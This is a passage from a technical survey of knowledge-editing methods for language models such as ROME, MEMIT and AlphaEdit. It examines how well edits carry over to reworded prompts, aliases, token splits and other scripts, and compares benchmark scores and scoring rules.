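Liu and colleagues changed the prompts more drastically. They joined each prompt to its new object and asked the model whether the resulting statement, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", was true or false. The results below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit is a 2025 method based on MEMIT.

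| Dataset | MEMIT, completes the prompt | MEMIT, answers "true" | AlphaEdit, completes the prompt | AlphaEdit, answers "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 86.0 | 31.2 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 82.4 | 47.3 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 42.0 | 16.8 |

The gap is large, and it's plausible that an edit tuned to make the model write "English" doesn't make it mark "English" as correct. But the right answer is always "true", so the score also depends on how readily a model answers "true" regardless of the statement. With EMMET on MQuAKE, the model completed only 38.2% of the prompts with the new object but answered "true" 74.1% of the time. A fairer test would pair each statement with one that names the old object. If the edit worked, the model should answer "true" to the statement that Slovenia is in Antarctica and "false" to the statement that it is in Europe.

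Multiple-choice questions can also test an edit, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* includes them in its tests. They avoid the problem of a model that prefers one word, as long as the position of the correct answer varies.

### Edits in deeper layers

Whether an edit works on a reworded prompt also depends on which layer is edited. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers. Their main test used two-hop questions from MQuAKE, which combine two facts. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model must identify the building and then its country. After editing one of the two facts, the researchers also asked about each fact separately. For example, they tested an edit made with "The tallest building in the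 world is" by asking "Which building is the tallest in the world?"

The table gives success rates in percent. The first-hop and second-hop columns give results for reworded questions about the edited fact, with 240 and 359 cases respectively. The next column tests for damage to the unedited second fact after a first-hop edit. The last two columns come from a separate test on 100 CounterFact facts, scored by the comparison rule.

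| Edited layer | First hop, reworded | Second hop, reworded | Unedited fact | CounterFact, edit prompt | CounterFact, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 90.4 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 73.0 |

Edits at deeper layers generalize much worse. General damage to the model can't explain this, because accuracy on questions about the unedited fact stays at about 91%. Much of the decline doesn't show up under the comparison rule. Edits at layer 20 still score fairly well on CounterFact rewordings but fail two thirds of the first-hop questions.

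He and colleagues suspected that edits fail on reworded prompts because the rewording changes the subject's key. For 500 MQuAKE edits, they measured the cosine similarity between the subject's key in the original prompt and its key in a reworded one. The average similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. They concluded that this difference between the keys is part of the reason edits fail to generalize.

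That is plausible, since attention in each layer can mix more of the preceding words into the key. But both quantities could fall with depth without one causing the other. GPT-J has 28 layers, so an edit at layer 5 leaves more than twenty layers in which attention can carry the new value to later tokens, while an edit at layer 20 leaves only seven or eight. By layer 20, attention may already have carried the old answer from the subject to those tokens. In 46% of the edited cases that He and colleagues examined, the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens.

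Even with a high success rate on the edit prompt, a late edit could fail on a reworded prompt that produces an identical key. The search finds a value that works for the edit prompt using the layers after the edit, but a reworded prompt may depend on layers that have already run.

The cosine is also an imperfect measure of retrieval, because retrieval depends on whitened similarity. In the test, He and colleagues put eight sample questions and answers before each question, so the keys may have differed more than those of two short prompts.

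Rewordings that start with the subject's name could help distinguish between the explanations. Their keys match the edit prompt's at every depth, so if success on them also collapses at layer 20, differing keys can't be the reason. If success stays high on these rewordings but drops on prompts with new words before the name, differing keys become the most likely reason, though the new words might still interfere later on. Either way, on GPT-J, an edit at layer 5 handles new wordings far better than one at layer 20. Editing several layers at once raised the scores further but reduced specificity.

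### Paraphrase scores from 2025 and 2026

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix P that removes its effect on keys from ordinary text. From the formula that Liu, Gao and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, give for AlphaEdit, it follows that after a single edit another key k' receives

r × k'^T P k* / (1 + k*^T P k*)

where r is the change that the edit asks for. This is MEMIT's expression with P in place of C_0^-1. AlphaEdit therefore still depends on the similarity between the two keys, but counts only directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

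The next two tables compare success rates on paraphrases, in percent. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a token of the new object as correct if it is among the model's five most probable tokens. ROME's efficacy of about 99% in their tests implies that they made the edits one at a time, or nearly so. Liu, Gao and Wu made their edits in batches of 100, following AlphaEdit's protocol. "Realistic" means the question-answering setup from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, with instructions, free generation and a language model as judge.

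CounterFact:

| Source | Model | Edits | Scoring rule | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1 | Teacher forcing | 45.2 | 51.3 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1 | Realistic | 42.0 | 46.0 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 | Teacher forcing | 42.2 | 51.6 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 | Realistic | 49.1 | 55.7 | – |
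| Chen and colleagues | GPT-J | Probably 1 | Top five tokens | 83.8 | – | 63.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Probably 1 | Top five tokens | 46.1 | – | 45.0 |
| Liu, Gao and Wu | GPT-J | 2,000 | Comparison | 50.7 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| Liu, Gao and Wu | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | Comparison | 63.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 |

zsRE:

| Source | Model | Edits | Scoring rule | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
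| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1 | Teacher forcing | 81.1 | 85.8 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 1 | Realistic | 65.6 | 63.4 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 | Teacher forcing | 97.1 | 96.1 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 | Realistic | 78.9 | 78.1 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-J | Probably 1 | Top five tokens | 97.8 | – | 94.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Probably 1 | Top five tokens | 91.6 | – | 85.3 |
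| Liu, Gao and Wu | GPT-J | 2,000 | Most probable token | 52.7 | 93.5 | 95.8 |
| Liu, Gao and Wu | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | Most probable token | 1.3 | 31.4 | 88.4 |

AlphaEdit's advantage appears after many edits. For single edits to Qwen3-8B, it generalizes no better than ROME, and it does worse on zsRE. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, it does far better than both ROME and MEMIT, but on GPT-J, MEMIT does almost as well.

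For single edits, MEMIT again scores higher than ROME on CounterFact paraphrases under both scoring rules that Yang and colleagues used. On zsRE, neither method is consistently ahead.

### Why scores for the same method differ

With GPT-J, ROME scores 99.5% on CounterFact paraphrases in the layer-5 test by He and colleagues and 83.8% in the table above. The corrected version, C-ROME, scored 50.0% when its developers tested it in 2024 with a stricter rule. All three figures seem to be for single edits. Liu, Gao and Wu report 50.7% after 2,000 edits, which is chance level under the comparison rule, as you'd expect from a model that the edits have ruined. C-ROME's similar score comes from working models that produced the new object for half of the paraphrases. The effect of a ruined model is clearer in ROME's scores on Llama 3, which are 63.5% on CounterFact but 1.3% on zsRE, where a broken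 model can't score by picking one of two answers.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, isolated the effect of the scoring rule. They used MEMIT to edit 2,048 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, 16 at a time, and scored the same kind of edits by three rules. MEMIT scored 86.6% by the comparison rule, 46.2% when the new object had to appear in 20 generated tokens, and 31.2% when each of its tokens had to be the most probable one. These figures combine edit prompts, paraphrases and specificity prompts, so they aren't generalization scores. The unedited model scored 61.4% by the comparison rule. Of the four editing methods tested, MEMIT ranked first by the comparison rule, third by generated text and last by token matching, so the choice of rule can change which method looks best.

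A more realistic scoring rule can sometimes give higher scores. On Llama 3, it raised ROME's CounterFact paraphrase score from 42.2% to 49.1%, possibly because many of the paraphrases are open-ended. Teacher forcing requires the new object immediately, while a judge can accept it a few words later.

Longer answers raise the risk of accidental matches, which Pohl and colleagues found become more common beyond about 30 generated tokens. After an edit that changed where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model wrote about the Italian parliament and then gave his birthplace as Rome. The match with "Rome" counted as a success. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that most editing datasets have answers of fewer than five tokens, while evaluations often allow 512, and that exact matching rejects correct synonyms. The strict rule of Park and colleagues avoids some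 false successes but produces the false failures described earlier.

*KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main scores. A supplementary test used free generation and exact matching on 500 facts after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In that test, two of the compared methods, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, scored only 53.0% and 56.4% on paraphrases.

Implementation can affect results as much as scoring does. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in batches of 100, Liu, Gao and Wu reported 65.5% efficacy for MEMIT, using the comparison rule. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* reported 99.6% under the same conditions and rule, but used a version of MEMIT changed so that each new batch also protected the earlier edits. If an implementation's edits fail even on the original edit prompts, a low paraphrase score reveals little about the key.

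Batch size has a similar effect. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 fell to zero after 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time. MEMIT did best when all the edits were made in a single batch.

The datasets also differ in how hard their paraphrases are. Under the realistic rule, ROME's score on Llama 3 fell from 82.0% on edit prompts to 78.9% on paraphrases for zsRE, and from 87.7% to 49.1% for CounterFact. The zsRE paraphrases come from translating a question into another language and back, so they tend to stay close to the original. Many CounterFact paraphrases add unrelated text and don't call for one specific answer. The zsRE answers are also true, and the model gives some of them even before the edit. Under the top-five rule, the unedited GPT-J scored 29.9% on zsRE paraphrases and 2.6% on CounterFact paraphrases.

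Some edits are much stronger than others, even with the same method, model and dataset. As shown earlier, a single MEMIT edit in one layer produces only ρ/(1 + ρ) of the intended change, where ρ = k*^T C_0^-1 k*. Liu, Gao and Wu measured ρ for 500 edit requests per dataset. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, it varied by a factor of four to five on CounterFact and nearly 49 on zsRE. For example, an edit with ρ = 0.25 produces 20% of the change, while one with ρ = 1 produces 50%. If a new wording reduces an edit's effect, a smaller reduction is enough to bring back the old answer when the edit is weaker, so a dataset's average score is a poor guide to any single edit.

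## Testing the edit on aliases and other token splits

The rewordings in the last section kept the subject's name, so the vector at the last subject token always started from the same embedding. An alias often ends in a different token, which has a different embedding. Suppose you edit a fact about the musician Prince, using the prompt "The sibling of Prince is". The key comes from the end of "Prince". If a user writes his full name, Prince Roger Nelson, the model computes a key at the end of "Nelson" instead, a word that also appears in its training data as part of "Willie Nelson" and "Horatio Nelson".

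The edit works under the full name only if attention and the lower MLPs turn "Nelson" into a vector similar to the one for "Prince" before the edited layer. They have few layers in which to do this, because ROME typically edits layer 5 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers.

An edit made under one name can miss an alias even if the model knows that both names belong to one person. The model might connect the names only in a layer after the edit, or it might have learned the same fact separately under each name. Either way, it would give the same answer for both names before the edit and different answers afterwards.

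Some names are harder than others. Each of these could replace "Slovenia" in the prompt "Slovenia belongs to the continent of":

| Name in the prompt | What it tests | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Republic of Slovenia | An alias that ends in the original name | Antarctica |
| Slovenija | An alias with a different ending (the name in Slovene) | Antarctica |
| The country whose capital is Ljubljana | A description, which requires an extra step | Antarctica |
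| Slovakia | A different country with a similar name | Europe |

The last row tests specificity. Without it, an edit that made the model place every similarly named country in Antarctica would appear to work very well on aliases.

### Does the model know the alias?

Checking the unedited model first matters even more for aliases than for rewordings. If the unedited model doesn't complete "Slovenija belongs to the continent of" with "Europe", it may never have connected the name "Slovenija" with that fact.

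A model can also pass this control by guessing. "Slovenija" looks European, and a French-sounding name suggests that the person speaks French. A fact that is harder to guess is a better check. If the unedited model completes "Slovenija has its capital in" with "Ljubljana", it has probably recognized the country.

Asking the model directly whether two names refer to the same person is less reliable. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked unedited models this question in *Same Entity, Different Script*. Each of their 601 matching pairs combined a person's usual name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname from Wikidata. When the questions were in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 35.1% of the matching pairs with both names in Latin script, and 8.5% with both in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script. It rejected more than 98% of the pairs that didn't match.

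Qwen's preference for "yes" over "no" still tended to be stronger for matching pairs, so it had more information than these answers suggest. Adding one constant to that preference raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) from 52.5% to 87.9% on 120 held-out people with both names in Devanagari. Gemma-2-2b had the opposite bias, accepting 91.8% of the matching pairs in Devanagari but rejecting only 25.2% of the others. A direct question therefore partly measures how readily a model answers "yes", so it's better to test the old fact under each name.

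### Some early anecdotes

Informal trials from 2022, mostly on GPT-2, showed that a ROME edit can have uneven effects. One edit changed the model's answer about what cheese is made from. It also shifted the answers for some named cheeses, but not for "fromage", the French word for cheese. Another edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model answered "English" only when the prompt included her name, and still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

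These are individual examples, and the results varied with the prompt. They also involve different problems, since "Fromage" is an alias in another language, while the film prompt requires the model to work out who the actress is.

The named cheeses show that an edit can miss another name for its subject and still affect something else. Yan and colleagues found a similar overlap between the keys of different people. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys had a high whitened similarity to the keys of CounterFact subjects. For Michael Jordan, the closest match was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", another basketball player's name. The key seems to reflect the kind of thing a name refers to as well as the specific thing it names.

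### Rephrased names in CounterFact

Yan and colleagues tested this more systematically by having GPT-4o mini write ten rephrasings of each subject's name. They used the same edits to Llama-2-7B and the same scoring as in their paraphrase test. The table shows success rates in percent for two separate sets of rephrased names, with the paraphrase scores for comparison.

| Method | Original prompt | Rephrased names, set A | Rephrased names, set B | Original name, paraphrased prompt |
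|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 | 58.9 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| EMMET | 99.7 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 71.9 |

Changing the subject's name weakens the edit about as much here as changing the wording. The causes could differ, though, because a different key is a more likely explanation when only the name changes.

Rephrasing usually brought the whitened similarity below 0.4, so quite a few of these edits must have succeeded with less than half of the new value.

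The unedited model knew each fact under the original name, but it may not have known it under all the rephrased ones. If it had never connected some of those names with the fact, the success rate for the names it had connected would be higher than 61% for ROME and 73% for MEMIT. MEMIT scored about 12 points higher than ROME on this test but about 5 points lower on specificity, so its edits may simply have a wider reach.

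### Aliases in RippleEdits

Scores are much higher on RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks each alias first. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* to test whether an edit changes everything that should follow from it. It includes 2,000 edits about recent facts, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects. The aliases come from Wikidata, with an average of 4.7 alias prompts per edit for popular subjects and 1.3 for random subjects.

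The benchmark also has two kinds of multi-step question. Suppose that an edit gives Prince a new sibling:

- A question about the new object asks for the profession of Prince's sibling. The model has to combine the edit with something it knows about the new sibling.
- A question with a described subject asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The model has to work out that the founder is Prince.

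Cohen and colleagues discarded every edit that failed on its own prompt and every test prompt for which the unedited model hadn't given the original answer. For GPT-2 XL, an average of 71% of the test prompts about popular subjects remained, but only 33% of those about random subjects.

With these filters, alias accuracy was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, method and subset. Accuracy was much lower on multi-step questions. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% on questions about the new object and 37.7% on those that refer to the subject by a description, while MEMIT scored 35.3% and 39.1%.

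So an edit made under one name often carries over to an alias. It usually does when the model gave the old answer under both names before the edit.

Some features of the test make success easier, however. The model could generate up to 20 tokens, and its answer counted as correct if they included any accepted name for the new object. The prompts also tend to put the relation before the name, as in "The date of birth of … is". The original name and the alias then follow the same words, which may make their keys more alike. An edit prompt that begins with the name doesn't have this advantage.

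The filter probably favors easier aliases too, because a model that gives the same answer under two names is more likely to represent them similarly. The filtered aliases are the right sample for judging the edit itself, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will work for the names people use.

### Later scores on the same benchmark

Later papers report much lower alias scores on the popular subjects in RippleEdits. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) used 885 edits, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120. Both papers propose methods that change the model's activations while it runs and leave its weights unchanged, and both test ROME and MEMIT for comparison. The scores below are percentages and, unless marked otherwise, are for single edits.

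| Source | Model | Method | Aliases | New object | Described subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scialanga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 52.0 | 38.6 | 16.7 |
| Scialanga and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT, all edits at once | 7.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Scialanga and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 47.7 | 27.5 | 8.3 |
| Scialanga and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | MEMIT, all edits at once | 42.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
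| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | ROME | 53 | 22 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | ROME | 73 | 20 | 4 |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 79 | 18 | 3 |

Aliases are still easier than multi-step questions in every row but one. Described subjects have the lowest scores in most rows, as you would expect from an edit tied to a name. The phrase "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain the name "Prince". If the model identifies him only after the edited layer, no token produces a key like the one used for the edit. The prompt about Darrieux's film probably failed for the same reason.

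Aliases do worse relative to rewordings here than in the tests by Yan and colleagues. Scialanga and colleagues measured ROME's scores on CounterFact paraphrases at 73.7% on GPT-2 XL and 68.2% on Llama-2-7B, about 20 points above its alias scores. Cao and colleagues found a difference of 27 points on GPT-2 XL, but only 8 on Llama-2-7B. The comparison is rough because the paraphrases and aliases come from different datasets.

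It's harder to explain why ROME scores at least 86.8% on aliases in one paper and 52.0% in another, with the same model and the same group of subjects. Filtering could account for much of the gap. If the 29% of test prompts that Cohen and colleagues excluded for GPT-2 XL had all counted as failures, a score of 86.8% would have fallen to about 62%. This estimate is rough because the 29% includes every type of test prompt. Scialanga and colleagues also found inconsistencies in the dataset, which they suspect lower the scores.

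The lowest number in the alias column, 7.2%, evidently reflects severe, general damage to the model rather than a specific problem with aliases. With all 885 edits applied at once, GPT-2 XL answered only 3.75% of questions about the same subjects' other facts correctly.

A perfect alias score can mean little if it covers only the edits that succeeded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* attempted 100 RippleEdits edits under each condition, and between 18 and 99 passed the benchmark's check. The paper warns against comparing the scores without accounting for the different pass counts.

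An odd result from Cao and colleagues may have the same explanation. One version of their method scored 100% on aliases, although it produced the new answer to the edit prompt for only two of 120 edits (1.7%). If the alias score covered only successful edits, it was based on those two.

Similar caution applies to the alias scores in *SUIT*, which are 100% for AlphaEdit and for the paper's own method, but 13.1% for MEMIT. The test used 100 single edits, and all three methods scored exactly zero on questions that described the subject instead of naming it. MEMIT also retained the subject's other correct answers for the edited relation only 7.4% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two methods. This suggests that the problem was not specific to aliases. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, got 79% on aliases with single MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B.

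### Other ways to fail

Methods that don't use keys can also fail on aliases. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. In tests by Cao and colleagues, IKE produced the new answer for 96% of the edit prompts on GPT-2 XL and 93% on Llama-2-7B, but its alias scores were 1% and 5%. The examples may have taught the models to apply the new fact only to the exact name. Cohen and colleagues tested a simpler prompt-based method, which puts "Imagine that" and the new fact at the start of the prompt. Its alias scores, like all the others in their paper, were at least 86.8%.

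When an edited model fails a test, it does not always return to the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed prompts for ROME on each of three models, and only 20.5% to 27% of the responses contained the original object. In the rest, the model either avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", or gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The sample covers all types of test prompt, so the proportions may differ for aliases.

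### Aliases in UniEdit

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 311,142 edits from Wikidata in 25 subject areas. Its tests can combine an alias with a new wording, a reversed relation or several reasoning steps. Most methods did worse on these combinations than on aliases alone.

Some edit prompts already contain the alias. One is "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics) is a specialized branch of", with the object "construction engineering", and its alias test is about geotechnics. If the editor gives ROME "Geotechnical engineering" as the subject, the words in parentheses come after the subject and can't affect its key, and ROME stores nothing specifically at the key for "geotechnics". A method that trains on the whole sentence could benefit more from having both names in it.

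As in zsRE, the new facts are true, and the model may already know some of them. A test answer counts as correct if its tokens are among the model's five most probable predictions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.8% on the generalization tests before editing and 51.4% after ROME. On GPT-J, ROME raised the score from 33.0% to 45.3%. These totals include all kinds of generalization tests, so they don't isolate aliases, but they show that a post-edit score can be misleading without the unedited model's score for comparison.

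When the model doesn't know one of the other facts needed to answer a multi-step question, the benchmark's evaluators temporarily edit that fact in as well, whereas RippleEdits would drop the question.

### How a model assembles a name

Even the same name can reach the model as different tokens. Most current tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. The pieces mean little on their own, so the model has to combine them.

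*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an "inner lexicon", a store of whole words that the model retrieves from its MLP layers. The whole word's representation then appears in the vector at the word's last token. The model may retrieve a word in more than one layer. The paper also cites evidence that models "forget" the earlier tokens of a multi-token word or name, as if the representation of the whole had replaced them.

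Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located this process more precisely in Llama-2-7B. They used activation patching, which, like causal tracing, copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another. For English words, they traced the assembly to layer 1, where it takes two steps:

1. Attention sends a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, if necessary by way of the pieces in between.
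2. The MLP combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding.

In "Slovenia", "Sloven" sends a signal to "ia", and the MLP combines the two into a representation of the whole word. An edit at layer 5 comes after this step, so its key can represent the name rather than the fragment "ia". Two splits of the same name might then produce similar keys even if they end in different tokens.

If the model fails to assemble a name from its tokens, the key will probably reflect those fragments more than the name, and the edit may not take effect. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from early-layer vectors whether the model had assembled a word successfully. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When an edit fails on a name, such a probe could help an editor tell whether the model had failed to assemble the name or had recognized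 it.

An edit should usually carry over to a different token split more easily than to an alias. With a new split, the model only has to assemble the same word, whereas connecting "Prince Roger Nelson" with "Prince" requires knowing that they are the same person. That connection could form later than layer 1, and possibly later than the edited layer, so a deeper edit might work better for some aliases. On GPT-J, however, deeper edits worked much worse on new wordings.

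### Shuffled tokens

Yan and colleagues tested an extreme change by shuffling the tokens of the subject's name, so that "Sloven" + "ia" becomes "ia" + "Sloven". On Llama-2-7B, ROME's success rate fell to 13.0% and MEMIT's to 30.0%. On a second set of shuffled names, the rates were 13.7% and 32.0%.

The result confirms that a key depends on the order of the tokens. Shuffling often changes the last token, and even when it doesn't, the earlier tokens are out of order. A model that assembles words from left to right is then unlikely to recover the name.

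But Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a shuffled name doesn't keep the same meaning, and say they included it to show how keys shift when tokens change places. An edit about Slovenia doesn't need to work for "iaSloven", so failure here isn't a defect. Successes could even count against the edit, since they may mean that it affects text that doesn't name its subject.

### Spaces, capitals and spelling

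Ordinary variations in how people write a name make a more useful test. The least visible is a leading space. The GPT-2 and GPT-J tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "Slovenia" at the start of a text and " Slovenia" in the middle of a sentence have different tokens.

This affects the averaged key when the edit prompt begins with the name, because ROME's prefixes all put a space in front of it. With the default settings, 20 of the 21 keys in the average come from the version with a space, and only the bare prompt's key comes from the version without one. The bare prompt could therefore retrieve less of the edit, in addition to any effect of the unusual keys that GPT-2 produces at the first position. The difference is probably small for most names, since Gupta and colleagues found that averaging the key hardly lowered efficacy on GPT-J, at least under the comparison rule. Llama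 2's tokenizer normally adds a space at the start of a text, which removes most of the difference.

Capitals and misspellings can change the split more. "SLOVENIA" may split into short pieces that share nothing with the usual ones, and an extra letter can change every piece after it. The model might also not recognize a misspelled name, so each variant needs the same check on the unedited model as an alias does.

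These tests should keep the rest of the prompt fixed. They should also place each variant both at the start of the text and after other words, because a capitalized name may work in one position and fail in the other. It helps to check the tokens too, since different spellings can end in the same token and a difference of one space is easy to miss.

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that, across several editing and unlearning methods, models returned the old answer for 38.6% of alternative token splits.

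### Names in other scripts

A name in another script usually has entirely different tokens, and often more of them. In the tests by Gopal and colleagues, the models split Devanagari names into about three times as many tokens as Latin ones. The evidence suggests that this higher token count is not why Qwen2.5-7B recognized so few matching names in Devanagari.

Gopal and colleagues converted the Devanagari names to Latin letters with five automatic schemes. This cut Qwen's average name length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but didn't reliably improve recognition. Replacing the names with their usual Latin spellings brought the results back to the level for Latin names. The automatic schemes produced the usual spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of the names, so a familiar spelling seems to matter more than having fewer tokens.

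The gap appears in more than one script. When the questions were in Malayalam, Qwen accepted 5.3% of the matching pairs for 374 of the same people with both names in Malayalam script, and 48.8% with both in Latin script.

None of these models had been edited, so the results show how often a model may fail to connect two written forms of a name, not how well an edit would carry over from one script to another. If the unedited model gives the old answer for the name in Devanagari, the name is a fair test of the edit. It is also a demanding test, because the two forms share no tokens.

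## Finding out why an edit was missed

Suppose the edit moving Slovenia to Antarctica works on the prompt used to make it, but the model still completes "Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Europe". The alias may have retrieved too little of the new value. It may also have retrieved enough, but the value doesn't work in this prompt, or later layers brought back the old answer. These causes need different repairs, and you can usually distinguish a retrieval failure from the other two with a few extra runs of the model.

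### Diagnosing one failed prompt

The following order comes from the formulas for ROME and MEMIT, not from a published experiment:

1. Run the failed prompt on the unedited model. If the answer isn't "Europe", the miss says little about the edit.
2. Find the last subject token and record its key, k', in the edited layer. Compare k' with the stored key k*, using both the cosine and the retrieved share.
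3. Run the prompt on the unedited model again, but replace the edited layer's MLP output at the last subject token with v*.
4. If the model now answers "Antarctica", the value works in this prompt and the key was at fault. If it doesn't, the cause is the value or the later layers.

The first step is to check whether the answer is really a miss. If the model gave the new object first and mentioned the old one later, as in the Guillaume Durand example, the prompt did trigger the edit.

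You don't need the covariance matrix to compute the retrieved share if you still have the original weights. With Δ = Ŵ − W, ROME's formula gives Δk' = sΔk*, so

s = (Δk')^T(Δk*) / ‖Δk*‖²

The same calculation works for MEMIT, one layer at a time, if you record the keys in the edited model. It then gives the share relative to what k* receives. In a large batch the result is only approximate, because other edits contribute to both vectors.

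If the cosine is high but the share is low, whitening has magnified a small difference between the keys, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. If both are low, the two prompts produce substantially different keys even before whitening.

With MEMIT, you can place the value by hand by adding all of δ to the residual stream after the highest edited layer. If the prompt describes the subject instead of naming it, the last token of the description is the natural place to try adding it.

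Replacing the output with v* also removes what the layer would have returned for k' before the edit. To test the retrieved share alone, set the output to

Wk' + t(v* − Wk*)

and raise t from 0 to 1. At t = s, this is exactly what the edited layer returns for k'. The lowest t that produces the new answer is the share that this prompt needs. Here is how the results might look for four prompts (the numbers are invented):

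| Prompt | Share received | Share needed | Answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia belongs to the continent of | 1.0 | 0.4 | Antarctica | – |
| The continent that includes Slovenia is | 0.6 | 0.5 | Antarctica | – |
| Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of | 0.3 | 0.5 | Europe | Key |
| Ljubljana is a European capital. Slovenia belongs to the continent of | 0.8 | More than 1 | Europe | Value or later layers |

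The alias would work if it retrieved half of the change instead of 30%, so a better key could fix it. In the last prompt, even the full change isn't enough.

A value can also pass this test because it is so strong that it produces the new object after almost any prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, give the example of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, after which the model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On their prompts about a subject's other attributes, GPT-J preferred the right answer to the new object 79.7% of the time before editing, but only 11.9% of the time after a ROME edit. CounterFact's usual specificity score barely reflected this damage, falling from 82.4% to 79.5%. As a control, you can also place v* in "Slovenia has its capital in". If the model answers "Antarctica"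 there too, its success on the prompt that had failed shows only that the value is strong.

Repeating causal tracing on the failed prompt is less informative. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got a different layer for each (12, 16 and 20). If tracing the failed prompt gives a different layer, that is therefore weak evidence that the edit is in the wrong place.

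### The case that keys are unstable

Researchers disagree about which cause is most common. Yan and colleagues say it is the key. They recorded keys in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B for 100 CounterFact facts and compared them by whitened similarity, the measure in ROME's formula. They then divided each result by the similarity of the subject's key with itself, which gives exactly the retrieved share for an edit stored at that key.

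The results were usually below 0.4 for rephrased names and between 0.2 and 0.9 after long unrelated text. But aliases vary too much for a single number to describe them well. In a two-dimensional plot of the keys for Slovenia, some rephrased names lie close to the original and others far away.

Yan and colleagues also derive how similar a key must be for an edit to work. They use logits, the scores that a model gives to words before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that the old object leads the new one by ε1 before the edit, and that the new object should lead by ε2 afterwards. (A lead of about 2.3 means a probability of about 90% when only two words compete.) They simplify the rest of the model to a single attention layer, whose matrix W_V carries the value to the end of the prompt. A key with whitened similarity β to k* retrieves βv*, which must close the whole gap:

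β (w_new − w_old)^T W_V v* > ε1 + ε2

Here w_new and w_old are the vectors that the model uses to score the two objects. A dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, so every equivalent name needs at least

β_min = (ε1 + ε2) / (‖(w_new − w_old)^T W_V‖ ‖v*‖)

For an unrelated key, the right answer must keep its lead over the new object, ε3. This gives an upper bound on |β|:

β_max = ε3 / (max_w ‖w − w_new‖ ‖W_V‖ ‖v*‖)

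where the maximum is over the whole vocabulary. In ROME's exact formula, the retrieved share takes the place of β, and v* − Wk* takes the place of v*, but the argument is the same.

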